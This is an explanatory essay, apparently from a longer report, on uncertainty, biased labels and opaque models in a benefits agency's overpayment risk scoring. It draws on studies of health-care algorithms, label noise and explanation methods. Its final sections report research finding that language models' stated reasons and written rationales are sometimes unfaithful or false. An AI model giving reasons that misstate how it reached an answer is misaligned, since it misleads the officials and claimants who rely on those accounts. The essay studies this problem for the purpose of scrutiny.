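4. A single label from B reveals the hidden fact and removes the whole bit.

Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: chance, missing knowledge that more data of the same kind would supply, and missing knowledge that only data from a different source would supply.

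In the benefits agency, region B could be a district whose claims nobody has investigated. The district uses its own form for irregular earnings, and the agency doesn't know whether the form works. If it does, 10% of the claims made on it contain an overpayment, and if it doesn't, 90% do. The agency considers both possibilities equally likely. This example is a noisier version of the proof, which Young also covers. Its numbers match the second row of the table, with 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

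Another 10,000 investigations in other districts would not reduce those 0.53 bits, because no other office uses the form. Investigating one randomly chosen claim on that form would reduce them to 0.21 bits on average, and investigating three would reduce them to 0.06.

Real districts are seldom so isolated, so Young also considers a training set with a few cases from region B. More data of the same kind then helps, but very slowly. If one in every 10,000 routine investigations happened to fall on a claim made on this form, an average of about 0.30 bits would remain after 10,000 routine investigations, compared with 0.06 after three investigations chosen for the purpose.

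A calibration check can miss this problem, as it can with the late-reporting employers. If there were many such districts and the form worked in half of them, a score of 50% for every claim on the form would be perfectly calibrated overall but badly wrong in each district.

### When separately trained models agree

Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models separately and measuring how much they disagree. Young tested this method on the noisy version of the proof with groups of eight small neural networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000.

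The disagreement vanished because the networks had learned their task well. They trained on many simulated problems, half with a true rate of 10% and half with a true rate of 90%. With no information about which rate applied, they all converged on 50%, the prediction that minimised their expected error. Anyone who applied the formula to these predictions would get the bottom row of the table and attribute all the uncertainty to chance.

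This experiment may not describe an agency's situation, because an agency would more likely train its models on a single set of old files. Young analysed training on one dataset using linear models with more adjustable numbers than training cases. Many different sets of values for those numbers fit the data perfectly, and the set a model ends up with depends partly on its random starting values. Doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance of the predictions, although the data are unchanged. Young expects practical systems to fall somewhere between these two situations. In the uninvestigated district, agreement between models would therefore be weak evidence that only chance remained, and disagreement might partly reflect the spread of starting values set in the software.

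### Naming the data that would help

Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data, and answers that this concedes the point, because one then has to specify which data. In practice, systems that select cases for labelling often request more samples of the most uncertain kinds of case from the same source, as if the literal definition were true.

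Defenders of the distinction largely accept this condition. Heiss and colleagues avoid the terms "more data" and "irreducible", and describe the choice using a table of records. Adding rows (more cases) reduces epistemic uncertainty, while adding columns (more facts about each case) can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. They note that people first have to agree on what counts as a row. If the agency treats each claim as a row, another month of earnings figures is a new column, but if each monthly payment is a row, the same figures are new rows.

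Heiss and colleagues tested part of this on six text-classification datasets. When they added training examples, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell on all six datasets with groups of 50 models, and on five of the six with groups of five. Their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose on some datasets and fell on others. They call the measurements noisy and want many more experiments, but the results suggest that the split can show whether more training examples would help. The results don't apply to the uninvestigated district, where the agency needs examples from somewhere else.

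Bickford Smith and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the reducible part is well defined only when the analyst has specified how much each kind of error matters, how the model learns and how new data will arrive. They still find the formula useful. In their experiments, choosing new training examples by its epistemic term produced better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though the term was a poor guide to what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest that the term tracks what the model will learn from the next few examples, which is what matters when choosing them. The risk-assessment specialists described in *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, likewise stress collecting different types of data instead of repeating the same design.

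Beside each uncertainty on a chart, the agency should write what anyone could collect to reduce it and what that would cost. A manager can do more with "Investigate three randomly chosen claims made on the district's form" than with "Epistemic, 0.53 bits". For another uncertainty, the entry might be 1,000 more files from self-employed claimants, or a new field for late-reporting employers. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, similarly advises keeping the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but following them at once with exactly what they mean. If nobody can think of anything to collect, or it would cost too much, the agency can treat the uncertainty as chance for now. The chart should record this as the agency's decision, with a name and a date, so that someone can reopen it when a new source of data appears.

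A small trial can test an entry before the agency pays for all of it. If 200 more files from self-employed claimants don't improve the model's predictions for this group, the agency has less reason to buy the other 800. But that doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, because a missing field or an unexamined district would give the same result.

Collecting the right data can also burden people. In the district with its own form, three households would face an investigation that nothing in their files justified. The alternative, though, is to give everyone who uses the form a score of 50%, when the true rate is either 10% or 90% and three investigations would probably show which.

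## Checking the training data

A model that reproduces the mistakes in its old records will pass a test on other files from the same archive, so someone has to check the records themselves. It is sensible to follow the order in which a file is created, checking what the agency counts as the correct answer, who records it, which claims nobody examines, which claimants rarely appear, and which facts are never recorded.

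### What the label measures

A proxy label records something easy to count in place of the thing that matters. A well-known case involves a commercial model widely used in American health care to help choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's scores with patients' actual health. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the sample included 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision.

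The model's inputs came from insurance claims and excluded race. Its label was each patient's medical spending in the following year. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, MIT lecture slides that reproduce much of the article, Autor (2025) asks students what could be going wrong when the model ignores race and its predictions are calibrated for both races. An auditor who compared the scores with spending would have passed the model, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

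The fault appeared when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead. Among patients whom the model rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Care for Black patients also cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whichever reasons apply, a model that predicts spending accurately will underrate the needs of people who get less care when they are ill.

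Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation equates need with the number of chronic conditions. It also relies on each patient's recorded health, so the 46.5% figure is an estimate of how large the fault was, not a forecast of what a retrained model would achieve.

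The obvious remedy is to change what the model predicts, and here doing so lost fairly little accuracy. The researchers trained new models to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergencies and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three predicted each of these outcomes reasonably well. They differed most in predicting costs. The top 3% of patients chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for those chosen by the chronic-conditions model. HealthExec reports that retraining on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. But counting chronic conditions may still understate illness among people who seldom see a doctor, because a condition enters the record only when somebody diagnoses it.

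Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. A better label can also uncover something that experts had missed. Slides from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, give an example involving knee X-rays. Doctors' standard severity grades did not explain a gap in pain between groups of patients. A model trained on patients' own pain scores explained much of that gap from the X-rays alone, which suggests that the cause was in the knee.

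An accurate label can still measure the wrong thing. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. Another program, trained on the same records, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, probably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, often in intensive care. The deaths were recorded correctly, but the doctors needed to know who would be in danger if everyone received the same care. Better record-keeping cannot show this, because the patients did not all receive the same care.

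The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it phones everyone who starts a new job to remind them to report their pay, and these calls prevent most overpayments. A model trained on the results will rate new jobs as safe. If the agency then stops the calls, the overpayments will return.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and colleagues. Reviewers imagine that a model predicts the label perfectly and consider which concerns remain. For the agency, a perfect model would predict what investigators write down, including their oversights, and perhaps attribute the agency's own mistakes to claimants. A more practical check is to train the model on one proxy and test it on others. The agency could test whether the model's scores also predict the overpayments that claimants report themselves,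 or the decisions that survive an appeal. A poor result would show that the labels measure different things, but not which one was at fault.

### Who recorded it, and with what error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for errors that people make when they label cases. For person i, case j and occasion t, they write the tendency to give the correct label as

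Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the true answer, βⱼ for the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ for the labeller's stable habits and σᵢⱼₜ for passing circumstances such as tiredness. A formula converts the total into the probability that the labeller labels the case correctly. In the benefits agency, a claim involving three part-time jobs is difficult for everybody, while one investigator may be stricter than her colleagues about missing payslips. If she handles most of the claims from one district, the model may treat the district as a sign of overpayment.

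This fault shows when two investigators label the same files without seeing each other's answers. They can also disagree because they consistently differ about what the right answer is, and the framework adds a term for such differences in interpretation. For example, investigators may disagree about whether a claimant was "careless" because they expect different things of people, while the question of whether a payment exceeded the legal entitlement has a right answer, at least if the rules are clear.

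Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled answers without knowing who had given them. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for clear ones, though this figure is partly circular, since the researchers used the pattern of answers to identify the ambiguous pairs. The four were also less likely to reject their own earlier answers on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones. They had apparently read the ambiguous sentences in their own way and still stood by that reading.

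Chew and colleagues conclude that a consensus label can hide real differences of interpretation. They acknowledge that people who consistently agree may just share a shortcut or the same training, and that their test was narrow, with four labellers on one task.

Having several people label each claim works best against independent mistakes. If three investigators each mislabel 10% of claims independently, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. This triples the labour and does nothing about a mistake that all three share. If the staff manual misstates how to deduct a self-employed person's expenses, three investigators will probably agree on the wrong answer. Voting is also a poor way to define "careless". The agency should set that definition openly, because it is a policy that claimants may want to challenge.

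### Claims that nobody examined

Unequal detection can distort a score even if every recorded overpayment is genuine. Suppose the invented agency's 10,000 claims are split equally between two groups, and 5% of the claims in each group were actually overpaid. Past investigators caught 80% of the overpayments in the first group and 40% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
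| Actual overpayments | 250 | 250 |
| Overpayments caught | 200 | 100 |
| Overpayments filed as correct claims | 50 | 150 |
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded rate | 4% | 2% |

A model that fits these records perfectly gives the first group an average score of 4% and the second 2%, so it rates the first group as twice as risky, although the two are equally risky. A calibration check against other files from the same archive will show the same rates, so the model will look excellent. A million more records of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong rates. If the agency then assigned 600 random checks in proportion to the scores, the first group would receive 400 and the second 200. About 380 people with correct claims in the first group would face a needless check, compared with 190 in the second.

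*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses data from an American survey that recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and also gave everyone a blood test. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the true risk for every racial group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers think this may partly reflect unequal access to doctors. They could detect the error only because the survey tested people whether or not a doctor had examined them.

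Files often don't show whether anyone checked a claim. Guerdan and colleagues call outcomes that exist only for some past decisions "selective labels". Courts, for example, can observe whether a defendant is rearrested before trial only if a judge released him. The agency should therefore record three values: overpaid, correct and not examined.

Marking the claims that were never investigated doesn't show whether they were correct. Suppose 5% of the agency's 10,000 claims were overpaid, and it found 300 of those overpayments by investigating 1,000 claims. If it counts the other 9,000 claims as correct, the training data will have an overpayment rate of 3%. If it drops them, the rate will be 30%, because investigators chose claims that looked suspicious. Adjusting for the recorded reasons for suspicion would help, but it can't account for unrecorded ones, such as something an investigator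 heard on the phone.

A thorough audit of randomly chosen old claims avoids this problem. If the agency re-examined 1,000 claims from each group, it would expect to find about 50 overpayments in each. The measured rate would vary by chance, usually between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so the second group's recorded rate of 2% would stand out as too low, though the first group's 4% might not. With only 200 claims per group, the range would be roughly 2% to 8%, and the audit might be inconclusive.

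The larger audit would re-examine about 1,900 people whose claims are correct. It could also repeat the original fault. If investigators missed overpayments in the second group because its employers pay cash and issue no payslips, the auditors may miss them too.

### Thin and missing groups

When a group has few files, its score depends heavily on chance or on patterns in other people's files. If the true overpayment rate among the thirty self-employed claimants from the previous section is 5%, there is a 21% chance that their files contain no overpayments, in which case a flexible model might predict that self-employed claimants are never overpaid. There is also a 19% chance that the files contain at least three overpayments, which would make the group look at least twice as risky as it is.

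Overall accuracy barely reveals errors in a small group. If a group accounts for 30 of 10,000 claims, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The agency can check for this by counting the files and overpayments in each group, then reporting each group's errors separately with a range that allows for chance. No test on the archive will reveal a group that is missing from it altogether, so the agency also has to compare the archive with an outside list of the people it serves.

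Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, probably because the training data included too few Black speakers. They advise that a small group may need more than its proportional share of the training data if its outcomes follow a different pattern from everyone else's. If the pattern is the same for everyone, an agency may do better to spend its budget on whichever files are cheapest to collect. The agency needs some data from the small group to find out which situation applies.

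### Variables to add and variables to drop

A missing variable can make a score too high for some people and too low for others, as with the late-reporting employers discussed earlier. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured this effect in their diabetes data by leaving out race and ethnicity. Among people the resulting model gave a 1% risk, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%, so relying on the model would mean that nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a worthwhile test and about 9% of White patients had one that wasn't worthwhile. Adding race corrected the estimates, although the researchers accept that there may be legal or social reasons not to use it.

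If the label is biased, however, adding a variable can make things worse. In the unequal-detection example, a field that identifies the two groups lets the model reproduce the difference between 4% and 2%. If the agency deletes that field, and no other field reveals the group, the model's predictions will average 3% for both groups. That is still too low, but the model no longer ranks one group above the other.

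Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, a modeller should drop a variable if, among people who are alike in the other variables, it is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood in the model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

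They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from the American health-care study. They compared two models that both predicted spending. One used 150 variables, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 variables that described current health. At every programme size, the simpler model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients. Dropping variables therefore helped even though the target stayed the same.

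The rule is hard to apply because it depends on how a variable relates to the true outcome, which the agency usually cannot observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining true labels for a small sample, or testing the choice under a range of assumptions. They also prove that extra variables do no harm if the label's errors are unrelated to any of the variables. An agency should therefore examine its label before deciding which variables to add or remove.

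### Relabelling and the mistakes that remain

If an audit gives the agency the correct detection rate for each group, it can divide the recorded rates of 4% and 2% by 0.8 and 0.4 to get the true rate of 5% for both. But 200 of the 9,700 claims on file as correct contain an overpayment, and the calculation doesn't show which ones.

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, study this remaining problem, where "label noise" means errors in the labels. Compared with the recorded label, a prediction may look right or wrong. Compared with the truth, it may be right or wrong. They define "regret" as a mismatch between the two:

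Regret = 1 if the apparent mistake differs from the actual mistake, and 0 otherwise

For instance, if an investigator overlooked an overpayment and the file records the claim as correct, a model that predicts the claim is correct will appear to be right when it is wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that the expected regret for a case equals the probability that its label is wrong, given its features and the recorded label. The agency therefore cannot reduce regret by choosing a better model. It has to correct labels or make fewer predictions.

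Nagaraj and colleagues tested this on five clinical datasets. They treated the existing labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained some models without correcting for these errors and others with a standard correction that accounts for the known error rate. The table gives the results for predicting death in a dataset of 20,334 patients.

| Positive labels changed | True error, ignoring noise | True error, with correction | Regret, either way | Patients whose label might be wrong |
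|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 69.5% |

The correction worked well on average. At the highest noise level, it cut the true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, close to the rate with hardly any noise. But regret stayed at 19.5%, because the same labels were still wrong and nobody knew which. The researchers call this a "lottery of mistakes". Everyone with a negative label is exposed to it, since any negative label might originally have been positive.

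The last column of the table can make the risk look greater than it is. At the 5% noise level, over half the patients were at risk of a wrong label, but each had only about a one in twenty chance of getting one. The correction also had a benefit that isn't reflected in the regret figure. In a lung cancer dataset at the 40% noise level, it reduced the share of predictions that looked right but were wrong from 23.4% to 11.3%. More predictions then looked wrong but were right, which is usually less dangerous if somebody checks them.

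Nagaraj and colleagues find the doubtful cases by generating many plausible versions of the true labels, training a model on each, and counting how often its prediction for a case disagrees with that version's label. An agency could relabel the cases with the highest counts or drop them from training. On one dataset of patients in shock, dropping the 20% of training cases with the highest counts reduced test error by 14.9% compared with a baseline method. The method's main limitation is that it needs the error rates in advance, and an agency would probably have to audit a random sample to get them.

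Because relabelling is expensive, reviewers may concentrate on the cases where the model is least certain, but these may also be the hardest for people to label. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated this trade-off on three public datasets. With correct labels, choosing uncertain cases improved average accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over choosing at random. Labelling errors concentrated among difficult cases reduced this advantage more than random errors did on one dataset, but not on the other two. On average, the advantage never disappeared, even with 30% of labels wrong.

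However, on one dataset the same strategy caught fewer true positives when Uy held the false alarm rate fixed. An agency that limits how many innocent people it investigates would care more about that than about average accuracy. Checking only uncertain cases also can't show how often the archive as a whole is wrong, so the agency would still need to set aside part of its budget for claims drawn at random.

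## Judging a model whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Even if an agency corrects every label in its archive, it may not know what its model learned from them. In 2018, researchers tested a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest x-rays. It did well at first but much worse on images from other sites. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* explains that the network had learned to recognise a particular x-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were already at high risk. Accurate labels would not have prevented this, and nobody could find the fault by reading the network's millions of internal numbers.

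### Kinds of opacity and what would remove them

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner published it. Publishing a large neural network would help far less, because its scale and character would still make it hard to understand.

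In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what can stay hidden from experts with full access. She distinguishes knowing the rules a system follows (functional transparency), knowing how its code carries them out (structural transparency), and knowing what happened when it ran on particular data and hardware (run transparency). The table combines the two accounts.

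| What is missing | Example in the benefits agency | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The supplier refuses to release the model | Publication, or confidential access for an independent auditor |
| Skill | The agency holds the model, but none of its staff can read it | Training, or an outside expert |
| Knowledge of the rules | Thousands of numbers produce each score, and nobody can state the pattern | A simpler model, or else tests of how scores respond to changed inputs |
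| Knowledge of the code | A standard function silently treats blank earnings as zero | A map of the program, and a second program to check its results |
| Knowledge of the run | The system scored a claim using last year's earnings file | A log of the data, software version and hardware behind each score |

Creel argues that a system can have any of her three forms of transparency without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew exactly which function they wanted to calculate, yet they found coding errors when they compared two standard software packages. Conversely, an expert can trace every step a small neural network takes on one image and still be unable to say why it classifies images as it does. An agency that asks its supplier for "transparency" should therefore say which kind it wants. It should also ask how often the supplier retrains the model. *Practical Judgment,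 Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that a new version may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### What an unexplained score leaves unknown

Suppose a claim scores 70%, and the employer then confirms the claimant's wages to an investigator. This removes most of the reason for suspicion if a missing payslip raised the score, but hardly matters if a change in the household did. An investigator who can't see what raised the score can't tell how far to lower it, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Judges who use COMPAS have the same problem. Rudin notes that the tool's score doesn't include the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this.

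Opacity therefore makes it less certain whether the reasons behind a score apply to the case at hand. This matters less when someone can check the answer directly before acting on it. For example, if a security system flags a person as armed, a guard can look at the video and see whether he is. An investigator can go through a claimant's payslips to find out whether there was an overpayment, but that check is itself the burden the claimant objects to.

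The claimant also needs to know the grounds for the suspicion to contest it, as *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* stresses. Someone who learns that a missing payslip raised her score can send the payslip, but she can do little with "70%" alone. Müller (2020) adds in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that opacity makes bias worse, and that removing bias means tackling both together. He also reports the objection that critics may apply a double standard, since human officials often explain their decisions poorly.

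Responsibility for an opaque model's mistakes is harder to settle. Rudin complains that a company can profit from a complicated score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a typing error in its inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, nevertheless reject the idea that nobody can answer for such mistakes. They argue that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few could fully explain one. The comparison seems fair for people who are trained and free to disregard the output, but it is much less fair to a junior official who is neither.

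### Readable models or tested reliability

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She objects to the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the remaining cases. For the agency's 800 flags, that would mean at least 80 wrong explanations, and investigators wouldn't know which ones.

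Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for records with meaningful fields. Her main example is a list of rules that a learning program, CORELS, produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would make organisations report how well readable models perform on the same task.

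One defence of secrecy that applies directly to benefits is DWP's fear that disclosure would help fraudsters. Rudin argues that a system people can game is probably poorly designed, because improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That argument works for credit but less well for fraud, since someone who learns that missing payslips attract attention can forge one. DWP could still show the model to an auditor without publishing it.

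Other critics doubt that readable models perform well enough, or that people can reliably understand them. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that such models can't solve many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect a readable model still can't reliably find an explanation that is both correct and free of irrelevant conditions. For example, a claimant's path through a decision tree may include a question about her age even though either answer would have led to the same result. But the article also reports that software can work out correct explanations for decision trees and lists very efficiently, so people's difficulty in finding them is a reason to add such software rather than to prefer an opaque model.

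Durán and Jongsma start from the opposite end. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe an opaque system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can support that:

- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or an accident of how someone built it
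- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that explanation programs can't provide this justification, because they are themselves opaque. A doctor who sees a clear diagram still needs a reason to believe that it describes the model. Rudin also distrusts these programs, so the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. But the argument hardly applies to a three-rule list, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That may be true for skin images, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a claim form with eleven fields.

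Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add that an opaque system may already have made such a choice. A recommendation for chemotherapy could include assumptions about how much pain is worth an extra year of life, and neither doctor nor patient would see them. They also point out that Durán and Jongsma at one point call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which seems to conflict with the pair's main claim.

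Their more damaging objection is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that has correctly learned to predict severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may still overestimate the danger there, and patients may have needless surgery. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a system's reliability varies between hospitals.

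The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose 100 of its 800 flags fall on employees of one large firm whose payroll software misreports wages, and 80 of these are right. The firm then repairs the software. If the model still flags 100 of its employees but only five of those flags are right, the agency's correct flags fall from 350 (44%) to 275 (34%), while the test record still shows 44%. If the model were a readable list that added points for working at that firm, an official who heard about the repair could remove those points the same day. With an opaque model, the agency would have to wait for enough wrong flags to accumulate and then find out where they came from.

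If an agency uses a short claim form, the supplier of an opaque model should therefore have to show what that model does better than a readable one. The case for relying on tests is stronger where no readable model performs nearly as well, provided that someone keeps repeating the tests. The x-ray network gives some support to both views. Rudin says that a readable model would have exposed the network's fault, but testing the network at other sites exposed it too.

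### Testing from the outside

An assessor who can't see inside a model can change a file and score it again. If filling in a blank payslip field lowers one claim's score from 70% to 40%, the missing payslip affected that claim's score. She should repeat this on many claims and sometimes change several fields together, because a model may react to a combination. The altered files should resemble real ones. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, note that a dishonest developer can fool popular explanation methods by exploiting the unrealistic cases those methods generate.

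She can also build a simple model and compare the two on claims that were not used to build either one. Suppose a ten-line points list also flags 800 claims, of which 340 contain an overpayment. Switching to it would mean ten more missed overpayments and ten more needless investigations a year, a gap small enough that chance alone could produce it. In return, every investigator could see why the list had flagged a claim. Extra complexity may add little accuracy. When Pratama and Tseng combined five models to predict loan defaults, the combination missed only six fewer of the 1,422 defaults in the test set than a tuned random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest isn't readable either, but the result shows why a supplier who claims higher accuracy should say how much higher it is.

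Finally, she can demand the test records. They should show which claims the supplier used, who selected them, which version of the model was tested, and what has changed since. A record of failures is particularly useful, and a supplier that has none may not have tested the model widely enough.

### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods partly automate this kind of probing. LIME, one of the best known, creates slightly altered copies of a case, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

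Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original case, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in the simple model g. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP, the main alternative, divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributes on average when combined with the others.

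Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools that explain model predictions for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered explanations that disagreed. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since the methods measure different things. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

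The researchers then ran six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Because agreement varies this much, an assessor has to measure it for her own system.

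Practitioners had no good way to resolve these conflicts. In a further study with 25 participants, 86% of responses showed participants either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or saying they did not know what to do. This lets an organisation pick whichever explanation looks best. The agency should choose its methods before it sees the results, and report where the methods conflict.

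*XALIGN* (2026) suggests treating agreement between explanation methods as evidence and disagreement as a warning. On a credit dataset, three methods agreed on the effects of loan length and size. For age, they agreed only about the youngest applicants. Two also found an effect among several older groups, where the third found almost none. An official could cite the length of the loan with some confidence, but should be wary of citing age.

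However, an explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. Her objection doesn't affect the finding that black defendants who did not reoffend got worse ratings more often, because that comparison doesn't depend on knowing how the tool works.

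Turning an explanation into prose can add further mistakes. Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to their loan model and found that the two shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them quite differently. They gave the top four factors for each applicant to a small language model, which wrote a short rationale. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when the figures showed they lowered it. This shows that instructions in the prompt aren't enough to prevent such errors, although one case with a 2.7-billion-parameter model doesn't show how often a current system would make them. A simple program could compare each written claim with the figures before anyone reads it.

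### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can also give reasons for its own answers, and these often sound convincing. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to test them. The researcher adds one detail to a question, such as the word "secretly" in a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the detail changes the model's judgment, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the researchers ask the model for a change that would reverse its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer reverses.

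In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested cases where a model said it had rejected an option because a fact was missing. Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing among films or people, each described in a short profile. When a model rejected an option because its profile didn't mention, say, the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence mentioning it and asked again. The control was an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

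The stated reason seemed to matter when three models chose among four options. Where only one of the two added sentences changed the choice, the sentence supplying the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The effect was not statistically significant with six options or with three other models. Even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints about missing facts were false because the profile already contained the fact.

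In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a language model would answer, with and without its explanations of earlier answers. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A model's stated reasons are therefore informative, but an official who relied on them would still misjudge the model in many of the cases she would have got wrong without them.

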